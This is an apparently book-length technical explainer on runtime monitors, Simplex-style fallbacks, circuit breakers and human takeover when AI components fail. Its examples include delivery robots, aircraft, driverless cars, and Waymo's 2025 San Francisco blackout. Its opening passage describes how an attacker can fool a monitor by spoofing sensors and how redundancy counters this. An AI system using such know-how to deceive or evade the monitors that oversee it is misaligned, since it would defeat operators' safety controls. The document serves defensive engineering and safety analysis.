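These calculations assume that the monitor's errors happen by chance at some measurable rate, which isn't true of errors an attacker causes. Someone could shine a torch at the robot's light meter on a dark street, and the meter would report 12 lux while the camera received almost no light. Encrypting or authenticating the signal wouldn't help, because the meter accurately measures the light that reaches it.

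Extra meters help only if there are enough of them. If one of two meters may be wrong and they read 12 and 3 lux, the monitor can't tell which is right. With three meters, the two good ones outvote the bad one. If two meters may be wrong, the monitor needs five, because four can split two against two. In general, to withstand q corrupted measurements, the monitor must be able to work out the state of the system from the measurements left after any 2q are removed.

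Al-Eryani proved a version of this rule for AI that controls mobile phone networks, where the monitor relies partly on reports from phones that an attacker may own. The result assumes that measurements have no noise and that the AI can reach the states the attacker hides. Under these assumptions, a monitor that switches to the fallback only after the system leaves its normal region keeps the system safe if and only if the rule holds. The monitor only needs to determine which side of the safety limit the system is on, which can make the rule easier to satisfy.

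Measurements that the attacker can't influence are especially valuable. In a simulated network of six cells, adding a third trusted counter inside the base stations let the monitor withstand six corrupted channels instead of two. A monitor that reads only messages from AI agents can't withstand even one. These figures come from a small, simplified model, and Al-Eryani cautions that they would differ in other networks.

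When the rule does not hold, at least two states of the system fit the same readings, one safe and one unsafe. No amount of computing can tell them apart, so the monitor must give up some safety or some service. In one simulated attack, a monitor that assumed the system was in the safe state never switched to the fallback, and the system went more than 50 times past its safety limit. A monitor that switched whenever any plausible state was too close to the limit kept the system within 58% of it.

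The cautious monitor would stop the robot from using the image model whenever any one of its light meters read below 10 lux. An attacker with a torch would then have to light every meter to keep the robot driving on the image model in the dark, but anyone could stop the robot by covering one meter with a dark cloth.

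## What takes over when the AI component is cut out?

Usually a simpler fallback takes over, and it must do so while it can still keep the system safe. Control engineers have a standard design for this, the *Simplex architecture*, which sets in advance the latest point at which control can switch to the fallback.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the design in a 2001 paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has four parts:

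- The high-performance controller normally runs the system. It can be a neural network that nobody is able to verify.
- The high-assurance controller does only the essential job, and is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe.
- The switching rule predicts the state that each command from the high-performance controller would lead to. If that state is in the recoverable region, the command goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

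*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program may rearrange a list but can't add, change or delete items. A checker confirms that the list is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program may take. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could take the fast program's place.

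A program can easily check that a list is in order, but it often can't check whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex only has to check that the system will still be recoverable after the command. Sha would reject any command that might make the system unstable and give the rest the "benefit of doubt".

The second controller should be simple because reliability depends on complexity as well as effort. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, gives the model as

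R = e^(−C/E),

where C is a program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and the units absorb the running time. Suppose a full-featured program has C = 1 and the team can spend E = 10. One program is then 90% reliable. If the team splits into three and each group writes its own version, each version is 74% reliable, and a majority vote is right 83% of the time even if the versions fail independently. A program one-tenth as complex, written with a third of the effort, is 97% reliable. The model is crude, but it shows why a team with a fixed budget might prefer one simple backup to several complex ones.

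### The last moment to switch

Suppose a loaded delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, and they take half a second to act. To stop, it needs

2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 1 + 2 = 3 metres.

If something is in its way, the brakes must take control before the gap falls to 3 metres. At 2.9 metres the robot hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Foo makes the same point about a car heading for a wall, which the driver can't avoid by braking just before the bumper touches it. At a speed of v, the recoverable region for this robot is every gap d for which

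d ≥ 0.5v + v²/2.

Suppose the software checks the rule every tenth of a second. The gap is 3.1 metres, the image model has returned an empty list, and the planner's next command is to continue at 2 metres per second. That would reduce the gap to 2.9 metres, so the software rejects the command and brakes. If the gap were 5 metres, the same command would go ahead, even though the image model had failed, because the robot would still have room to stop later.

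The rule works the same way whether the image model failed because of darkness, a software bug or an attacker. But the robot has to measure the gap with ultrasonic sensors or some other source that doesn't depend on the model. The rule also has to allow for the state of the pavement and for anything that moves.

| Situation | Gap at which the brakes must take control |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s, dry pavement, still obstacle | 1 m |
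| 2 m/s, dry pavement, still obstacle | 3 m |
| 2 m/s, wet pavement that halves the braking, still obstacle | 5 m |
| 2 m/s, dry pavement, person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 6.75 m |

If the ultrasonic sensors can detect objects only up to 4 metres ahead, they can't protect a person who walks towards a robot moving at 2 metres per second. Even on dry pavement, they can protect that person only at robot speeds up to about 1.2 metres per second. The company can keep to that limit all day, or drive faster in daylight and rely on the image model for the protection the sensors can't provide. If it drives faster, its safety case must rely partly on the model.

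Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The robot's braking program should therefore run on its own processor. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup controller designs for setting no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. Physical faults are another weakness, because a robot with worn brake pads needs more than 3 metres to stop, and a rule calculated for new pads will switch too late.

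The recoverable region is harder to calculate for a machine with many interacting quantities, such as a drone's speed, tilt and rate of turn. Engineers often look for a quantity V, a little like energy, that always falls while the simple controller is in charge. With the state written as a list of numbers x, a common form is

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where P is a matrix that the engineers choose. All states with V(x) below some limit form an ellipsoid, and a machine that starts inside it stays inside. Sha's method is to find the largest such ellipsoid that breaks none of the machine's limits. The true recoverable region is often larger and less regular, so the rule switches earlier than it needs to.

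In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this waste by preparing several simple controllers in advance, each with its own certified regions. The software then picks the region and controller that suit the current conditions. They tested the design on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

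### Simplex in aircraft and cars

The Boeing 777 has used a version of this design since the 1990s. According to Sha, its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years by 2008. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

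Fighter aircraft use a similar rule to guard against the pilot's failures. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixed on a target. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system was introduced in September 2014 and estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These figures come from organisations that developed the system, and they don't include how often it pulled up needlessly. But a saved aircraft is strong evidence that the switch to automatic control worked, because these aircraft were undamaged and flying towards the ground.

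Self-driving cars are harder, because the simple controller has to know what is on the road. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design, uses a conventional program that groups points from a laser scanner into obstacles. Its designers proved that, under stated conditions, it detects any obstacle whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where x is the distance and k and b depend on the scanner and the program. The formula gives the distance at which the car is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height, and therefore the highest speed from which it can stop in time. If the AI misses an obstacle that this program finds, the car brakes to a halt. The program doesn't know where the lanes are, however, so it also brakes for objects that the car would have passed safely.

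In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the safety program use the AI's lane markings. The safety program brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. To imitate a missed obstacle in a driving simulator, they replayed commands the AI had given on an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

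| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The car didn't complete the route with either safety design when the obstacle was in its lane, because the test ended when the car stopped. In a second simulator, the safety program passed the obstacle's position back to a planner that could change course, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. The proof and the tests assume that obstacles don't move towards the car, that the sensors work and that the lane markings are right.

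Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety program may use an AI output only if that output is independent of the function the program guards, meaning that neither function uses the other's results. Independent functions can still fail at the same time. Suppose thick fog disables both the lane finder and the obstacle detector. Assume that a lane fault alone causes an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety program 30% of the time. By their formulas, the chance of an accident is then 55% with the AI alone, 10% with the older design and 23.5% with the new one. The new design completes more routes but gives up some protection against faults with a common cause.

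A Simplex design protects only what its rule covers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports tests that made a simulated car skip checkpoints, with 108 runs for each design. The car completed 44% of its missions with no guard, and a Simplex guard that checked only driving safety didn't improve on that. A guard that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the figure to 73%. A guard that checked only the mission's current state switched to its fallback about 30 times per run, but success stayed at 44% because the guard often acted after the mission was already lost.

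*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. It recommends using these models to help interpret the scene and suggest plans, while leaving control of the machine to separate software that engineers can check. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't report tests of the whole design.

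### Keeping a way out

A fallback may be out of reach when the AI fails. For example, a drone that loses its vision can't safely land on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes a controller that makes two plans at every step. One continues the mission, and the other reaches a safe place using only the instruments that work without the AI. Both plans begin with the same movement, so the second is still available if the vision fails during that movement.

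In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. It stayed close enough to land on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a way to reach the far side without vision. A second drone planned its landing only after its vision had failed, and came down on the road. Both drones had a perfect monitor, so the experiment tested planning, not failure detection.

The researchers tested both together on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its vision model, trained on 40,000 pictures from clear mornings, broke down in heavy rain or snow. They used 100 practice runs to set the monitor's limit, then tested the system on 900 more. The aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the monitor stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have failed.

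The delivery robot could follow the same rule at road crossings. If a crossing is 6 metres wide and the robot travels at 1.2 metres per second without the image model, it needs 5 seconds to cross. Before it leaves the kerb, it should confirm that, without the image model, it can hold its course for those 5 seconds and its other sensors can detect anything in its path. Otherwise it should wait, even if the image model is working perfectly. The robot takes a little longer at each crossing but never depends on the image model to get off the road.

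### Choosing a fallback

Some designs keep the AI in control and correct its commands. A *safety filter* changes each command as little as is needed to keep the system safe. Jäger and colleagues point out that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the limit, which wears out motors, and that its calculations may not finish in time. *Blending* gives the simple controller more weight as danger approaches. But if the AI steers left around a pillar and the simple controller steers right, the average drives the robot into the pillar.

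Other designs replace the AI's output or operate without it. The right choice depends largely on whether the system has a safe state. An aircraft has none until it lands, so its fallback has to keep flying it.

| Fallback | Main weakness | Aircraft in flight |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler verified controller | Engineers have to build and verify a second controller | Suitable if it can fly and land the aircraft |
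| Fixed limits on the AI's output | An output within the limits can still be wrong | Suitable only if every output within the limits is safe, and something else takes over if the output stops |
| Stopping in a safe state | The safe state may be out of reach | Unsuitable before landing |
| Reduced service, such as a lower speed | It may still need some of what has failed | Suitable if the aircraft can keep it up until it lands |
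| A second model from another supplier | Both models may fail on the same inputs | Useful only as an extra layer |
| Fixed rules | They cover only situations that their authors foresaw | Suitable for a few well-understood manoeuvres |
| Cached answers | They go out of date | Unsuitable for steering, because conditions keep changing |

A second model from another supplier is most useful when the first supplier has an outage or withdraws its model. It helps much less with dark images or unusual questions, because different models tend to fail on the same inputs. It also needs its own tests, because instructions that work well with one language model may work badly with another. Cached answers suit questions whose answers change slowly. For example, a shop's chatbot can safely reuse yesterday's answer about opening hours, but not about stock levels.

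### Circuit breakers and output gates

Software services usually have a safe state, because they can refuse a request. Their larger problem is that a failure in one part spreads to the rest. A *circuit breaker* is software that stops sending requests to a component after too many failures and returns a prepared response instead. An *output gate* checks the quality of each result before passing it on.

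*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 reports of failures in systems that combine several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong output. Operators took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

In one incident, a company rebuilt its document search index, but the rebuilding job switched to a different model for comparing texts. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The language model kept writing fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. A similarity gate with a limit between those values would probably have caught the change almost at once.

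Paul and Nandy tested the remedies by building a six-component system and introducing 23 kinds of fault, with 100 trials of each.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Components that a failure reached | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Separate memory and request limits for each component | Share of simultaneous requests affected | 78% | 28% |
| Three or more remedies together | Average time to recover | 28.7 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

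Output gates caught 73% of silent failures and added about 120 milliseconds to a typical request. All of these results come from the experimental system, not the 150 incidents. The researchers chose faults to match their own list of failure types and compared the remedies with a system that had only basic monitoring. They acknowledge that the improvement would be smaller for the many companies that already use retries with increasing delays.

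Their circuit breaker trips after five failures in 30 seconds, which may work for a small service but not for a busy one. A healthy service that handles 1,000 requests every 30 seconds and normally fails on 0.5% of them averages five failures per period, so the breaker would trip in about 56% of periods. A busy service should set the limit as a share of requests. Paul and Nandy add that a breaker for AI should measure output quality, because most AI failures return a success code.

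Something still has to answer the requests that the breaker blocks. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the payments company Trustly does this for its fraud checks. The main model uses several groups of data, many of them from customers' banks. If a bank's data are missing, a model trained without them takes over. If the main model is slow to respond, the software may try again. If none of these models can be reached, a small model inside the payment program makes the decision.

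The company can measure the fallback models' accuracy in advance, which it can't do for a main model that suddenly loses some of its data. On a standard measure of how well a model detects rare events such as fraud, the worst fallback model scored about 9% lower than the main model, and the built-in model scored 58% lower. Fewer than one payment in ten million reaches the built-in model.

The number of fallback models grows quickly with the number of data groups. Three groups can fail in six combinations that leave at least one group working. Polleti and colleagues give the general number as N factorial, but that is right only for two or three groups. The correct formula is 2ᴺ − 2, which gives 30 combinations for five groups. The researchers recommend testing the models beforehand and keeping only those that are clearly better than the rest.

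The time available also limits the choice of fallback. If a payment must have an answer within 300 milliseconds and each attempt may take 100, the software can try the main model three times, but then has no time left for a fallback. If the fallback runs alongside the main model, its answer is ready when the main model fails. Both must then process every payment, so Polleti and colleagues suggest doing this only for payments large enough to justify the extra computing.

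### Switching back

The condition for returning to the AI component should be stricter than the condition for cutting it out. Suppose the delivery robot stops using its image model when the light meter reads below 10 lux and starts again when it reads above 10. If the true level is exactly 10 lux, the meter's random errors of about 1.5 lux make each reading equally likely to fall above or below 10. At two readings a second, the robot would switch controllers about once a second.

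Raising the return level to 15 lux helps, but at a true level of 12.5 lux the robot would still change controllers about every ten seconds, because about one reading in 20 is below 10 lux and one in 20 is above 15. If the robot must also see a full minute of readings above 15 lux before returning, it will almost never return at 12.5 lux, but at 20 lux it will usually return after the first minute. The robot can wait this long because the simple controller is already keeping it safe.

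Circuit breakers apply the same idea. Paul and Nandy's breaker waits 30 seconds after it trips before letting requests through again. After the wait, many breakers let through a single trial request and resume full traffic only if it succeeds, because thousands of waiting requests returning at once could overload the component again.

Detecting a failure is often easier than recovering from it. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested this on an AI agent that answered questions by searching for documents. Each of 120 runs had 30 steps, and from the fifth step onwards the search tool received a question from a different task. A monitor measured how far each document differed from what the agent expected and averaged this over three steps. It raised an alarm when the average passed a limit, and counted the agent as recovered only when the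 average fell below 85% of that limit.

The monitor detected the problem in 79% of runs, about eight steps after it began. Only 3% of those runs, about three, recovered. The fault in the search tool never went away, so the result is weak evidence about recovery from a temporary failure. When Or removed the part of the controller that could change how the agent used the tool, no run recovered, which shows that a controller can't recover by adjusting the agent alone.

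Two of Or's other results show why a normal reading is weak evidence of recovery. An agent with no recovery controller adapted to the wrong documents until they no longer registered as surprising, so its readings improved while it drifted from the original question. Removing the part of the controller that limited how strongly new documents influenced the agent raised the recovery rate from 3% to 19%. According to Or, the rate rose because the agent adapted too readily, which lowered the reading without fixing the problem.

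The condition for switching back to the AI component should therefore include evidence that the cause of the failure is gone. For the robot, that could mean that the light level stays high and the image model passes a test with artificial pedestrians. If the cause is unknown, the safest choice may be to stay on the fallback until a technician has examined the robot. The fallback-safe controller for the taxiing aircraft is stricter, because after a fault it never switches back during the same run.

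### When the fallback causes the harm

A fallback that seldom runs may not work when it is needed. At a few million payments a month, Trustly's built-in model may go months without handling a real payment. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon, argues in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* that companies should avoid fallbacks where possible, because fallbacks are hard to test, their faults can stay hidden until an emergency, and they often make the emergency worse.

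Gabrielson's main example comes from Amazon's early years. The website kept delivery times in a cache on each web server, and if the cache failed, the server queried the central database instead. When the caches all failed at about the same time, the servers all queried the database and overloaded it. The website went down, and so did the warehouses that depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would probably have seen pages with no delivery times.

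The best-known case involving an AI-enabled vehicle happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over out of traffic, as planned for that case. The pedestrian was under the car and was dragged about six metres.

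California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so they would stay still after similar collisions.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because the fallback relied on the car's perception, which was wrong about what had just happened. A safer design would choose the response that does the least harm if the car has misunderstood the situation. Suppose a person is trapped in one such collision in 1,000. If dragging a person is more than about 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay still unless it has independent evidence that nobody is underneath.

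### Using the simple path every day

Engineers can answer Gabrielson's objection by making the fallback part of normal operation. If the robot's ultrasonic limiter runs all day, not just after dark, any fault in it will show up during ordinary deliveries. Both Simplex designs for self-driving cars run their laser-based program all the time, and the sorting example checks every list. Constant use nearly eliminates the long delay in discovering a broken backup, which made up most of the risk in the earlier calculation.

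Software companies can test a fallback by sending it a share of their ordinary traffic. If a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to its smaller model, that model answers 10,000 real requests a day, and engineers will know within minutes if an update breaks it. The drawback is that 1% of customers always get slightly worse answers, which may be unacceptable in medicine but is probably tolerable for film recommendations. Companies should also test the fallback at full load occasionally, because a model that handles 1% of the traffic easily may fail when it has to handle all of it.

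Another approach is to design the system so that it can continue without the failed part and doesn't need a backup to switch to. Each morning, the delivery company could send every robot its maps, its routes and a list of stopping places. If the network fails at noon, the robots carry on with what they have. They don't need an emergency download, which could fail or cause a sudden rush of requests to the server. They miss only new information, such as a street closure that afternoon.

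Neither approach works for everything. Running two controllers all the time costs more. Some fallbacks, such as an emergency landing without engines, are too disruptive to use every day, so engineers have to rely on simulators and planned tests.

### Switching too early and switching too late

The harm from switching late grows fastest at the start. If the robot brakes with s metres too little room, it hits the obstacle at a speed of

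√(2as),

where a is the braking rate. The table uses the robot from the earlier example, which travels at 2 metres per second.

| Gap when the brakes take control | Delay | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | None | No collision |
| 2.9 m | 0.05 seconds | 0.45 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 0.25 seconds | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 seconds | 1.4 m/s |
| 1 m | 1 second | 2 m/s |

A quarter-second delay is enough to cause a collision at half the robot's full speed. A needless stop delays the robot by about two seconds, plus any time it spends waiting. If the company triggers the brakes at 4 metres instead of 3, it loses a few seconds each time but gains half a second of protection against a slow sensor.

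Small losses can add up until people don't want to use the system. A robot that stops needlessly 100 times on a busy street arrives more than three minutes late. Bansal and colleagues' older design never hit anything, but it finished only one route in ten when there was a harmless obstacle in the next lane. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for fighter aircraft, says that Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. A pull-up that comes too early could spoil an attack or make pilots distrust the system.

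Switching to the fallback early is cautious only if the fallback is harmless in that location. On a pavement, the robot can brake at any sign of a fault. On a road crossing, stopping early could leave it in front of a lorry, so it should continue at 1.2 metres per second and brake only if the ultrasonic sensors detect something directly ahead.

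## Can people take over, and how is the plan tested?

People can take over from an AI component if they have enough time, they still have the skill, and enough of them are available at once. Sudden failure puts all three conditions at risk. An automatic fallback can stop a delivery robot, but a person usually has to decide how to get the robot past a fallen tree and a crowd of onlookers.

### Why a person comes last

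If a conventional program could do an AI component's whole job, the AI would usually be unnecessary. Adelard therefore expects a failing AI system to hand over to the person monitoring it.

People can't take over some tasks. Adelard's examples are finding patterns in very large data sets and running a fleet of vehicles that would need too many drivers. These functions stop when the AI fails, so the plan has to cover how to manage without them.

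Adelard also expects operators to be able to do the task by hand or with conventional tools. This conflicts with a common reason for buying AI, which is to employ less skilled, cheaper staff. If a delivery company hires remote drivers who have never steered a robot across a road, it can't rely on them to take over when the AI fails.

### What sudden failure asks of the person

When a component fails suddenly, a supervisor who has had nothing to do for hours must notice the failure, understand the situation and act within seconds. If the component weakens gradually, the supervisor can correct more and more mistakes and be fully involved by the time it becomes useless.

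Adelard lists the steps of handling an error as suspecting that something is wrong, explaining and investigating it, containing the harm, and correcting the fault. A sudden collapse leaves no time to follow that order, so the remote driver needs permission to stop the robot on suspicion alone and look for the explanation afterwards.

Laboratory research supports the worry about inactivity. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a correlation, where +1 means that performance always improved with more automation and −1 means that it always got worse. The average correlation was +0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to resume the task by hand.

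The trade-off looked much sharper in experiments where the automation went from presenting information to choosing the action, with averages of +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. But only two of those experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is uncertain. Most of the 18 experiments included students, and none trained people on failures beforehand. The rankings also don't show how much worse people performed.

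Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Even so, the result gives designers a reason to keep a person choosing actions when there is time. Adelard considers human approval of all or key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, though it may not suit systems that must decide quickly.

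### How long drivers take

Automated driving provides the most measurements of how quickly people take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or another device.

An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked to in a non-emergency. Some of that delay was probably by choice, because nothing forced them to hurry. After taking the wheel, a driver still has to understand the traffic. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on whether partial automation changes drivers' workload and how often they look away from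 the road before a takeover.

Suppose a car's AI fails to detect an obstacle 200 metres ahead, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The table shows how long the driver has before braking must begin.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h | 90 m | 3.7 seconds |
| 72 km/h | 40 m | 8 seconds |
| 36 km/h | 10 m | 19 seconds |
| 18 km/h | 2.5 m | 40 seconds |

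At motorway speed, an average driver would barely react in time, and a slow one would crash. These times also assume an alarm sounds immediately. After a silent failure, the driver has to notice the obstacle unaided.

UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for automated lane-keeping, normally gives drivers ten seconds to respond before the car begins its minimum-risk manoeuvre. This works when the car can anticipate its limits, such as the end of the motorway. For a severe failure, the regulation lets the car begin the manoeuvre at once. When there are only seconds to respond, an automatic fallback therefore has to bring the system to a safe state, and a person handles the recovery from there.

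### Whether skills fade

Doctors' skills may decline when AI does part of their work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

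The fall in adenoma detection is unlikely to be chance, but lost skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, and the centres were busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in total compared with 795 in the first. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had earlier achieved without it. This suggests that the workload or the mix of patients had also changed.

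Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although they rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A remote driver might likewise remember how to steer but be slow to work out where the robot is and what it has missed.

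New staff may never learn the skill. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those who worked by hand averaged 67%. A quiz taken soon after a single task is weak evidence about the effects of years of work, but the result gives companies a reason to check that recruits can do the job unaided, in addition to retesting experienced staff.

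### A thousand vehicles with the same problem

Even quick, skilled people can't help if too many vehicles need them at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles and each needs one minute of remote help every 100 minutes. The work comes to

1,000 × 1 / 100 = 10 minutes of help per minute,

which keeps ten operators busy all the time. Because requests arrive irregularly, the company needs a few more. The table assumes random arrivals and calls of varying length that average one minute.

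| Operators | Average wait on an ordinary day | Time to answer all 1,000 if they ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grows without limit | 100 minutes |
| 11 | 41 seconds | 91 minutes |
| 12 | 13 seconds | 83 minutes |
| 14 | 3 seconds | 71 minutes |
| 20 | Under 0.1 seconds | 50 minutes |

A centre with 14 operators would need 200 to answer everyone within five minutes if its AI failed, even though it seems to have staff to spare on an ordinary day.

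The human fallback also has a threshold. With 12 operators, the average wait is 13 seconds at ten requests a minute, 42 seconds at 11, and nearly five minutes at 11.8. At 12 or more, the queue never stops growing. A manager who watched waiting times as demand slowly rose would see little change until demand was close to the threshold.

The surge of requests may not clear while its cause remains. Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights, and each car that gets help reaches another dark junction five minutes later and asks again. Ten operators answer ten cars a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help once every 100 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes, gets help for one and waits for 94, so about 940 cars are waiting at any moment. Sending fewer requests helps far more than hiring a few more operators. If cars asked only after about 100 minutes of driving, ten operators could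 roughly keep up.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a spike and a backlog formed.

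Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, that signals began to fail at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic and other causes account for some of the 1,593 stops.

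The cars' driving software handled most dark traffic signals, but the human help it relied on in uncertain cases dropped sharply. Waymo says it designed the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

City agencies described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, which it considers an undercount, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

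The hotline should have been a backup, but Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the same surge in requests had delayed both remote assistance and hotline responses, according to the county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026). Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFMTA describes an earlier emergency, in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response.

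Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all 70 had been free and each request had taken a minute, they could have answered 829 cars in about 12 minutes. The much longer delays suggest that cars asked repeatedly, answers took longer, or many assistants were busy elsewhere, but outsiders can't tell which. When Senator Ed Markey questioned seven driverless vehicle companies, none disclosed how often remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

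Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking the region is the better remedy because it reduces demand, but it covers only power cuts. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

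San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size. In a later document about unaccompanied children in driverless taxis, the CPUC described the rulemaking as still open. The state's other regulator of driverless taxis, the Department of Motor Vehicles, ordered Waymo off freeways in November 2026, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones, not the blackout.

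### What helps people take over

Remote drivers need regular manual work because real failures give them too little practice. If 40 drivers share two collapses a year, and each collapse needs one driver, each driver handles one every 20 years on average. An hour of manual driving a week gives each driver about 50 sessions a year. The pilot study suggests that these sessions should include finding the robot on a map and judging what its sensors have missed, as well as steering.

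In a **staged handover**, the system passes control to a person in steps. The simple controller first stops the robot. The remote driver then watches the last ten seconds of video, confirms where the robot is, and takes control at walking pace. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise designers to decide in advance how the system or the person will recognise the need to intervene, how control will pass between them, and when it may return to the AI. A staged handover adds perhaps half a minute, so it works only where the system can wait safely.

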